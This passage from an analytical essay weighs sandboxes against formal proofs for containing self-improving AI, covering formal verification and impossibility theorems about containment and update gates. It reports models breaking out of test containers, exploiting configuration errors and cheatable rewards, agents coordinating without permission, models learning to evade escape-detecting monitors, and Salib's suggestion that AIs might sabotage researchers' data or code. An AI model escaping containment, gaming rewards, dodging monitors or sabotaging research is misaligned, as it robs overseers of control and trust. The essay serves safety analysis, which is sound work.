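The other reading is that the models had become too capable for their containers. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw, which a more careful check of the settings would not have revealed. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain an agent with modern hacking skills. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI concedes, as 凤凰网 reports, that even several layers of isolation can't be guaranteed to stop a more capable model. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment, they still found gaps.

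The two readings overlap, because a configuration error does harm only if the model finds it. To separate them, researchers could test successive models against one unchanged container, then test one model before and after a repair. If configuration is the main problem, old and new models should escape about equally often while the error remains, and neither should escape once engineers have fixed it. If capability is the main problem, newer models should escape the same container more often, and each successive repair should hold for fewer generations of models.

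The public evidence falls well short of that experiment. When Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations inside its own sandboxes, it found that models had exploited various configuration errors but none had broken through the boundary itself. 凤凰网 also attributes OpenAI's September escape to a configuration error, though OpenAI's engineers had spent the previous two months hardening that infrastructure. Configuration errors explain most of what Anthropic reported, while explaining OpenAI's July incident probably requires both configuration errors and model capability. Capability is the greater worry for a self-improvement loop, because engineers will keep making configuration errors as long as they keep changing their systems, and a stronger model will find more of them.

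The risk also depends on how often a model tries to get out. In OpenAI's July evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another without permission. To test the effect of bad training directly, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in, then put it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before that training.

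Developers can therefore lower the risk without changing the container, by correcting the rewards and checking that every task has a solution. Newer models may also behave better. Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, only the newest stopped once it recognised that its target was real, although Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. But a loop that produces training tasks faster than people can vet them could raise the risk. If a model's chance of trying and its chance of succeeding both doubled with each generation, the risk would quadruple, and a container that started with a 0.1% risk of failure would be almost certain to fail by the sixth generation.

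### Limiting the loop's computing power

A defender of containment can answer that a container needn't hold a superhuman model if it stops the model from becoming superhuman. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and the developer decides how much of it the loop may use. OpenAI showed that a developer can restrict this use when it put its largest run on hold. An escaped model would also leave the data centre behind. The dozens of servers that the models reached in July were enough to do damage, but far too few to train a frontier successor.

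A system can still improve under a hardware cap, however, because better code gets more training out of the same machines. The speedup Claude achieved in Anthropic's small-model exercise grew about 17-fold in eleven months, though the gains for a frontier model may be much smaller. Changes to the scaffold need no training at all. The cap can slow improvement, but only while the developer keeps choosing to apply it, and that means giving up the improvement the loop exists to produce. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold, smaller-scale training continued.

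### Whether the defence can keep up

The models that defend a container improve too, and OpenAI expects them to make its monitoring, alignment and security scale with the capability of the models inside. In the survival calculation, this would slow the growth of the risk, and even a partial slowdown makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by half with each generation instead of doubling, the chance of surviving ten generations rises from 28% to 89%. If the defence stops the growth altogether, the chance is 99%.

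Defenders also have advantages. They know how the container works, can attack it as often as they like before a new model goes in, and can fix the weaknesses they find. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. However, a model that loses reward in training whenever such a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

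The newest model is usually the best attacker. Defenders can test the container with an older model, which may miss what the new one would find, or use the new model and trust its report. They also have to notice when the container fails. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Anthropic's earliest incident supports this, since the company didn't find it until late July, though it happened in April. OpenAI's September alert came much faster, but a better monitor can't make up for a shutdown that doesn't work. This reply is the strongest of the replies, provided that the defence improves before each new model arrives and every other part of the container works.

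### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

The loop might also stop because the AI doesn't want it to continue. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the usual argument for AI risk to the AI itself. If people have reason to fear a more capable system with different goals, so does an AI that could build one. (Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

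The AI might try to avoid the danger by giving its successor the same goal. Salib imagines an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips. If the reward counts only the clips each system makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal competes for the same metal. A single shared reward doesn't solve the problem, because AI systems often learn goals that only correlated with the reward in training. The first AI might learn to value bending metal into clips, while its successor finds casting more efficient and learns to value that instead. By the first AI's standards, the successor wastes metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of parameters and pass them on, which is about as hard for it as for people.

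Such an AI's behaviour therefore depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order because each is harder than the one before. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would then wait to improve itself until it could build a successor safely, and progress would level off "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might still push other AIs to go ahead, but Salib thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than rival laboratories do, for example by showing one another their code.

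This argument hardly applies to how AI is being improved in 2026. Salib excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, and concedes that people may push AI to superhuman levels. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people decide to build each successor and the models do much of the work. A reluctant AI would have to refuse that work or resist it. Salib suggests that AIs might even spoil researchers' data or put bugs in their code to hold back progress. A developer would have to treat that as a loss of control, even if the slowdown benefited humanity.

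Progress also shows little sign of a plateau so far. METR found that it was speeding up at Anthropic, though this is a weak test of Salib's prediction because current models may have no lasting goals to protect and don't decide whether the work continues. GPT-4 could already explain the argument in 2024, but a model that can explain the danger won't necessarily act on it.

An AI should be less reluctant to make small changes to itself. If it edits only its prompts or tools, it keeps its weights and presumably most of its learned goals, yet many such edits can add up to a large improvement. Any reluctance would also end once the AI learned to align successors with itself. Those successors would serve the AI's goals, which may not be the developer's. Salib's argument is a reason to think an AI is less likely to start the loop on its own, but it gives no reason to expect a container to hold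 when the developer runs the loop.

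## The case for formal constraints instead of a box

A container has to improve whenever the model inside it does, and supporters of formal constraints want a safeguard that doesn't have to keep up. Even a very intelligent AI can't prove something false, so Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, regard mathematical proof as the best tool people have for controlling AI that is more capable than they are.

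Proofs would also help where containers are weak. A clever AI may persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out, but persuasion has no effect on a proof checker. Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with its training environments, whereas a checker runs at computer speed. A container protects people only while the model is inside it, but a proof about a successor stays valid after the successor leaves, as long as the proof's assumptions still hold.

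### Finding a proof and checking one

The plan depends on checking an answer being much easier than finding one, as it often is in arithmetic. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. If they try the prime numbers in order, they will fail 168 times before they reach 1009. Checking the answer, 1009 × 1013, takes one multiplication, and it doesn't matter whether the answer came from a mathematician or a lucky guess.

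Finding a formal proof can require an enormous search, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. But Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a running time that grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. They also note that the checker is only 300 lines of Python, which a programmer can read in an afternoon.

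The search gets easier if the prover can split the problem. If a proof consisted of 40 yes-or-no choices, there would be 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If the prover first finds a useful halfway point and then proves each half separately, each half has 2²⁰ candidates, for a total of only about 2.1 million. Programmers already build large programs out of small functions, and the boundaries between functions are natural places to split a proof.

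Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write both the program and the proof, but never the proof checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests training the proving AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only through a theorem prover. The AI would then know little about the outside world and have almost no way to affect it. This arrangement is still a container, though its channel to the outside is unusually narrow.

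### A tank that no controller can overflow

The owner of the water tank described earlier demanded a proof with every rewrite of the control program. Another approach is to check each action the program takes and prove something about the check, so that the program itself needs no proof.

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and drains at least 2 litres a minute. At the start of each minute, a controller proposes an inflow of u litres for that minute. If the current level is x, a simple gate accepts the proposal only when

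x + u − 2 ≤ 100.

Otherwise the gate keeps the valve shut for the minute. At a level of 97 litres, for example, it accepts an inflow of 5 litres, because 97 + 5 − 2 = 100, and rejects an inflow of 6.

We can prove by induction that the tank never overflows. The level starts at or below 100, so we only need to show that any minute that begins with a level x of at most 100 also ends at or below 100. If the gate accepts u, the level at the end of the minute is at most x + u − 2, which the check has limited to 100, or 0 if the tank runs dry. If the gate rejects u, no water comes in, so the level can't rise.

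The tank can't overflow partway through a minute either, if water flows in steadily and the drain never runs slower than 2 litres a minute. After a fraction t of the minute, the level is at most x + t(u − 2). This lies between x and x + u − 2, neither of which is above 100.

The proof holds however the controller chooses u. Suppose the drain removes exactly 2 litres a minute, the tank starts at 90 litres and a crude controller always requests 10. The gate accepts the first request, and the level rises to 98. It then refuses the next three while the level falls to 92, and accepts again. A smarter successor may work out the rule and always request 102 − x. It gets 12 litres in the first minute and 2 litres a minute after that, which keeps the tank full. The successor stores more water than the old controller, but it still can't exceed 100 litres, and the owner doesn't need a new test or proof.

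The strongest argument for replacing containers with proofs is that a container can become less likely to hold with each generation of the AI, while the tank's guarantee doesn't depend on the successor's ability. The owner can replace the controller ten thousand times without weakening that guarantee.

The guarantee assumes that the controller affects the tank only through u. If a successor could alter the level sensor or rewrite the gate, the proof would no longer apply. So even this example relies on a small container, which is harder to justify when successors may redesign more of the system around them.

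### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this kind of guarantee under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Such a system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier establishes how far the system satisfies the specification if the world model is correct. For the tank, the world model describes the inflow and the drain, the specification limits the level to 100 litres, and the induction proof serves as the verifier.

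The guarantee must be quantitative, but it doesn't have to be absolute. The verifier may prove either that a harm can't happen or that its probability is below some limit, ideally one chosen by society. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, be conservative. The tank's model does this by assuming a drain of at least 2 litres a minute, which also covers every faster drain.

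Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this much confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

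They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
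| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour is still untested. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is certain to be correct if the world model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people can rely on a proof they haven't read if they understand the checker.

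A high grade on one scale doesn't imply a high grade on the others. The tank's proof is short enough for level 10, but its specification is only at level 3 because it covers a single easy property. Critics doubt that anyone could write an adequate specification or world model for an AI that acts in the world at large.

An imperfect world model weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a guarantee of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the tank's drain has a one-in-a-million chance of blocking in any minute. Over a year of 525,600 minutes, the guarantee is 0.999999⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰, or about 59%, although the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that look for signs the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over. They also suggest approving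 a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

Guaranteed safe AI may suit a fast self-improvement loop because much of the work comes at the start. A developer has to repeat thorough tests for every new model. But once people have agreed on a specification and built good tools for proving that a system meets it, checking another system should take much less work.

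Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on whether developers should box an AI. Their framework lets an AI's output reach the world only after the verifier approves it, so it resembles a box with a mathematical filter on its only channel.

### Programs and chips that demand proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro make a bolder claim, calling provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in their subtitle. AGI here means AI with general abilities at or above the human level. They start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. The owner of a computer states the rules that programs must obey, and anyone who wants to run a program there supplies a proof that it obeys them. The owner's checker tests the proof against the program, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid.

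Early applications of the method concerned simple properties, such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can extend the method to far more complex properties, because it can find proofs too complicated for people to create.

They doubt that anyone could prove much about a large neural network because they consider its internals too messy. They would use networks to learn, then have other AI tools extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They think networks are so successful because they are easy to train, and that ordinary software could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently. This is the most speculative part of the plan, because the code extracted from a frontier model would have to reproduce abilities spread across perhaps a trillion parameters.

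The plan also covers hardware. A compliant chip would not run any program that lacked a valid proof. Other machines would check a "provable contract" before they acted. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not start without a proof that the order was safe. Higher-level contracts would govern changes to these rules, perhaps by requiring a vote. Someone who wanted to use AI to make and spread a virus would then have to get past the design software, the chips that run it, the synthesiser and the drones.

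This kind of hardware would address Turchin's objection that boxing protects nobody from an AI whose makers never boxed it. If every powerful chip required a proof before running a model, a reckless developer would have nowhere to run an unproved one. But that requires every manufacturer of powerful chips to cooperate. Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to impose the standard, much as they require evidence of safety before a company may sell a drug. Even then, chips already in use would still run models without a proof.

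Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no other approach will work, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every possible interpretation of the axioms. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

At most, this shows that every safe system has a proof of its safety, and even the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A developer who fails to find a proof therefore cannot conclude that the system is unsafe. The practical case for formal constraints depends on whether useful systems have proofs that people or AI can find with reasonable effort.

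### What seL4 cost

The best evidence on how much work formal verification takes comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can reach). According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of hand-written, machine-checked proof. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

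That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code, and 300 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 3,000 person-years. The estimate is probably too high for a project starting now, because the 25 years included a lot of new research and new tools. But Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

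The original result also had a large trusted base. The project's paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Later work shortened this list. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what.

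seL4 has held up well. Its *Fact Sheet* reports that no verified property has been violated since 2009 and that seL4 runs 2 to 10 times as fast as comparable systems. The project's claim of no violations is less impressive than it sounds, because a correct proof rules them out unless an assumption fails. Attacks by outsiders are a better test. Ammann reports that in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

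There is similar evidence for CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness. Researchers quoted on seL4's website used about six years of processor time to look for cases in which compilers produce wrong code. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which their tool found no such cases.

The seL4 project also has something close to an update gate, since it accepts no code change until the proofs pass again. The proofs now run to 1.3 million lines and cover more properties than the original ones did. The project therefore shows that people can preserve proved properties through many years of revisions. But each new version of seL4 is still a small program designed to be provable, which makes it far easier to verify than a newly trained model.

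### Letting AI write the proofs

If AI writes the proofs, most of that labour might disappear. Tegmark and Omohundro noted rapid progress in mathematics, where an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. Proofs about software are a different challenge because they rely on thousands of definitions and specialised techniques specific to one project.

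Researchers tried AI provers on this kind of work in early 2026. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes AutoReal, a language-model prover for projects such as seL4, and reports a success rate of 53.88% in one evaluation. In one example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but couldn't correctly use the proof technique that the project relies on. To fix this, the researchers trained a model on the task and added a program that repairs faulty steps by fixed rules. Failures like these use up time and computing power but don't endanger anyone, because the checker rejects every faulty proof.

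By September, AI agents were working on a whole operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used agents such as Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the hardware. The agents were good at the proofs once they had a clear specification, but they were bad at reasoning about concurrency (several processes running at once) and worse at finding the right concepts.

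When the agents worked on the file system, for instance, they described what each function did in terms of the raw contents of the disk. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish. After the researchers made them introduce the notions of a file record, a directory and a tree of directories, the specifications became much simpler and the agents completed the proofs.

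AI may well overcome these weaknesses, since a proof checker provides excellent feedback. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, the researcher David Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. A program can pass a hundred tests by handling only those hundred cases, but a proof has to cover every case. A model can still exploit a badly written specification, so people would need to spend their time getting the specification right.

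These results make it more plausible that developers will be able to afford verified software, but they give less support to the idea of verified successors. The programs studied are kernels with a clear design and an agreed purpose, while a new language model has neither a readable design nor a short statement of what it should do.

### How ARIA changed its plans

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and will end in late 2027. According to Ammann, who has since succeeded him, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

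ARIA planned to build the mathematical tools, train AI to use them and try out the results in industry. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on methods for providing quantitative guarantees. ARIA also invited bids for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning.

ARIA cancelled that grant before choosing a winner. Dalrymple said in the interview that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, so the abilities the grant would have paid for were likely to arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools, which it now intends for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel.

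Some of those tools are for systems that include neural networks, such as a power grid controlled by one. Ammann hopes to use certificates, which are compact mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system is safe. In the tank example, the water level serves as the certificate because it starts at or below 100 and no permitted step takes it higher. For a power grid, a person might never find a suitable certificate, but an AI could learn one and a small trusted program could check it. Developers could then prove properties of the system without rewriting its neural network as ordinary code.

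The second aim changed too. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would work to make society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that AI progress had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

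*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from the agency, puts funding for this work at £20 million. Under a call that opened in September 2026, each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security software with machine-checked proofs, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. Those attacks should help show whether the assumptions behind AI-written proofs hold in practice.

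ARIA changed course because it had come to expect more of AI as a prover and less of governments as enforcers, not because proofs had failed. Better AI provers would make proofs easier to produce, but the case for replacing containment entirely is now weaker, because chips that block unproved programs need the kind of international agreement that Ammann now considers unlikely. ARIA has meanwhile funded eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals include containing AI agents.

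## What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers think mathematics has already ruled out both containment and formal constraints. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment is impossible in principle. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI, and suggest letting differently misaligned agents keep one another in check. Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility claim to systems that modify themselves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026).

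All three rely on classical theorems about what computers can't do. The theorems are correct, but they rule out much less than these conclusions suggest.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program doesn't settle it, because a program that is still going after a year might stop a second later.

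Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it will loop. H would be wrong about this program either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue can't be right about an author who looks up the entry and then does the opposite.

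Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is much broader. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs the letter X" is such a property, whereas "has fewer than 1,000 lines" concerns the code and can be checked by counting lines. Safety is about what a program does, so the theorem applies to any definition of safety that makes some programs safe and others unsafe.

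The theorems exclude only a procedure that always finishes, is never wrong and returns a yes or no for every program. A procedure that may return "don't know" is easy to write, and how useful it is depends on how often it does so.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. The procedure must always finish, and it must be right for every program and input.

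Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I inside the computer, where it affects nothing else.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T halts, so it harms people exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by writing this program and applying Harm to it, without running the program. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

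Alfonseca and colleagues apply this general argument about programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program, that the state of the world can supply any input, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Predicting what the machine will do would then require predicting what every possible program does. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

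The following month, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that a developer needs to know about one particular program, not all programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict, and the seL4 project has proved important properties of a whole microkernel.

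One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no single procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When their paper appeared, researchers believed that about 40 remaining candidates of size five would run forever but hadn't proved it. An online collaboration settled size five in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. As Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, undecidability doesn't rule out solving the problem for a given size, but the method has to keep getting more complex as the size grows. They add that a superintelligence would be vastly larger than these programs, which is a good reason to expect the work to be hard but doesn't make it impossible.

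CSER also replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This was more convincing in 2021 than it is today, because AI agents now spend much of their time writing and running new code. But a designer can limit how long the code runs. As Melo and colleagues explain, a single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, while an agent that calls the network in a loop might not. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps ensures that the loop finishes too.

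CSER replies only that computability theory doesn't make advanced AI impossible to predict. It doesn't claim that prediction will be easy, and it regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk.

### A container need not predict harm

The other weak point is the definition of containment, which requires a container to let through everything harmless. Real containers aren't designed to do that. A computer with no network connection, for example, blocks harmless messages along with dangerous ones. The 40-bit limit on an oracle's answers comes from counting the possible outputs, so it doesn't require predicting what the oracle will do.

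An operator can stay safe without knowing whether T halts by running the two-step program on a sealed computer and switching it off after an hour. If T is still running at that point, the program never reaches the harmful step. If T has finished, the harmful step has no channel to the outside.

Somebody still has to judge each output the container lets out, but that is easier than predicting everything a program will ever do. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that applies a judging procedure to each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The filter works on any model that is certain to finish running, even one that nobody understands. The gate on the water tank filtered each proposed inflow this way, using a single inequality as its judging procedure.

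Nobody has a comparable procedure for judging an oracle's advice. A successor system is even harder to judge because it is itself a program, so the impossibility theorems apply to it too.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may work, but expect the error rate to be at best small, not zero. They also doubt that people would be justified in trusting a superintelligence the way they trust everyday software, most of which has no proof of safety. Their worry is reasonable, especially if a small risk recurs with every generation, but how serious it is depends on the size of the error rate, which computability theory doesn't determine.

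### Refusing what nobody has proved safe

A designer can also refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of safety, as with proof-carrying code. A proof checker accepts the two-step program only if someone supplies a proof that T never halts. It will also refuse some harmless programs that have no proof. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the designer no longer requires the checker to accept every harmless program.

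Alfonseca and colleagues reject this option. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence must be general if it is to help with epidemics or poverty. The halting problem doesn't establish this claim about which useful systems people can verify. Melo and colleagues point out that a designer can build an endless supply of proved systems by starting from a finite set of proved components and combining them only in ways that preserve the proved property. Guaranteed safe AI relies on the same possibility.

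Melo and colleagues also note that a model with a fixed input size that is guaranteed to halt can, in principle, be checked on every input. In practice there are far too many inputs, since a prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Some methods avoid trying every input, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works in every case. Großmann also cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing a fundamental limit on monitoring, but adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

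Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine is not enough if the machine then changes itself. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next change will preserve a given safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe.

The theorem is sound, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. Let the property be that a program answers every input. Let the update rule add 1 to all of a program's answers, unless its answer to input 0 is 0, in which case the rule replaces it with a program that runs forever. The theorem applies to this rule, so no algorithm can predict its effect on every program. But suppose the first program answers 1 to every input. Its successor answers 2 to every input, the next answers 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops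 changing, yet a short induction proves that every version will answer every input.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a designer can avoid the theorem by permitting only a small, fixed set of changes, though this makes the AI less capable. He also discusses requiring a proof before each action, but notes that this would prevent the AI from taking some safe actions.

### An update that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

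*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) contains the result that bears most directly on self-improvement. Its update gate is a procedure V(p, q) that reads the current program p and a proposed successor q, and must always finish, returning 1 to accept or 0 to reject. Each program has a true score J, which may be impossible to compute, and an update is good if J(q) > J(p). As before, a sound gate never accepts a bad update and a complete gate never rejects a good one.

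Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 if a program given the input 0 stops and outputs 1, and let J be 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. For any gate V, there is a candidate q that runs V on the pair (p, q) and then outputs

0 if V(p, q) = 1, and 1 if V(p, q) = 0.

To do this, q needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, much as programmers can write a program that prints its own source code.

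The gate always finishes, so it must either accept or reject q. If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate has accepted an update that isn't an improvement, so it isn't sound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed p, the result is close to Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. The candidate is an extreme example of a familiar problem, in which a system learns what its evaluator rewards and optimises for that instead of the real goal.

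### Searching, guessing and hiding

A developer might accept less than a verdict on every candidate. Suppose a search procedure receives the code of a program that generates proposals. The procedure only has to return one good proposal if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none.

It is also impossible to build a search procedure that always finds an improvement on a program p among a generator's proposals when there is one, and correctly reports when there isn't. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal is a new program q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. q runs the search procedure and outputs 0 if the procedure chooses q, and 1 if it doesn't. If the procedure chooses q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, then q is the only improvement on the list, and the procedure has either returned a copy of p or wrongly reported that no improvement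 exists.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every good update with probability at least 2/3 and accepts every bad one with probability at most 1/3. Because the gate always finishes, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept the update if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

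A secret gate is harder to exploit, but some candidate still defeats it, and a system that sees which proposals pass can gradually learn to predict the gate's decisions. Giving the gate a memory doesn't solve the problem, because at any moment it acts as a fixed gate, so the first theorem still applies.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because the gate in their model is a fixed program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. This allows for human judgement but doesn't guarantee that the judgement will be good. Users of Claude Code, for example, approved nearly every request it made.

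### What bounded tests restore

The guarantees become possible again if the gate is given a more limited task. Suppose it considers 50 proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and tests each for at most 1,000 steps. It can run them all and return the first that scores higher than the current program within the limit. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, returns only proposals with a higher measured score, and always finds one if the list contains one and every proposal arrives in time.

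The self-referential trick fails here because q would have to run the gate inside itself. The gate's tests take more than 1,000 steps in total, so q would run out of time and score 0. Real improvement loops already have time limits and finite lists of candidates, so the impossibility theorems don't apply to their measured scores.

The measured score can still rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens every time. Suppose there are ten tasks and the true score is the number that a program eventually gets right. The gate counts only correct answers that arrive within the time limit. The first version gets all ten right, but too slowly. Each update makes the program fast enough on one of the slow tasks and makes it fail another slow one.

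| Version | Correct in time (measured score) | Correct but too late | Wrong | All correct (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

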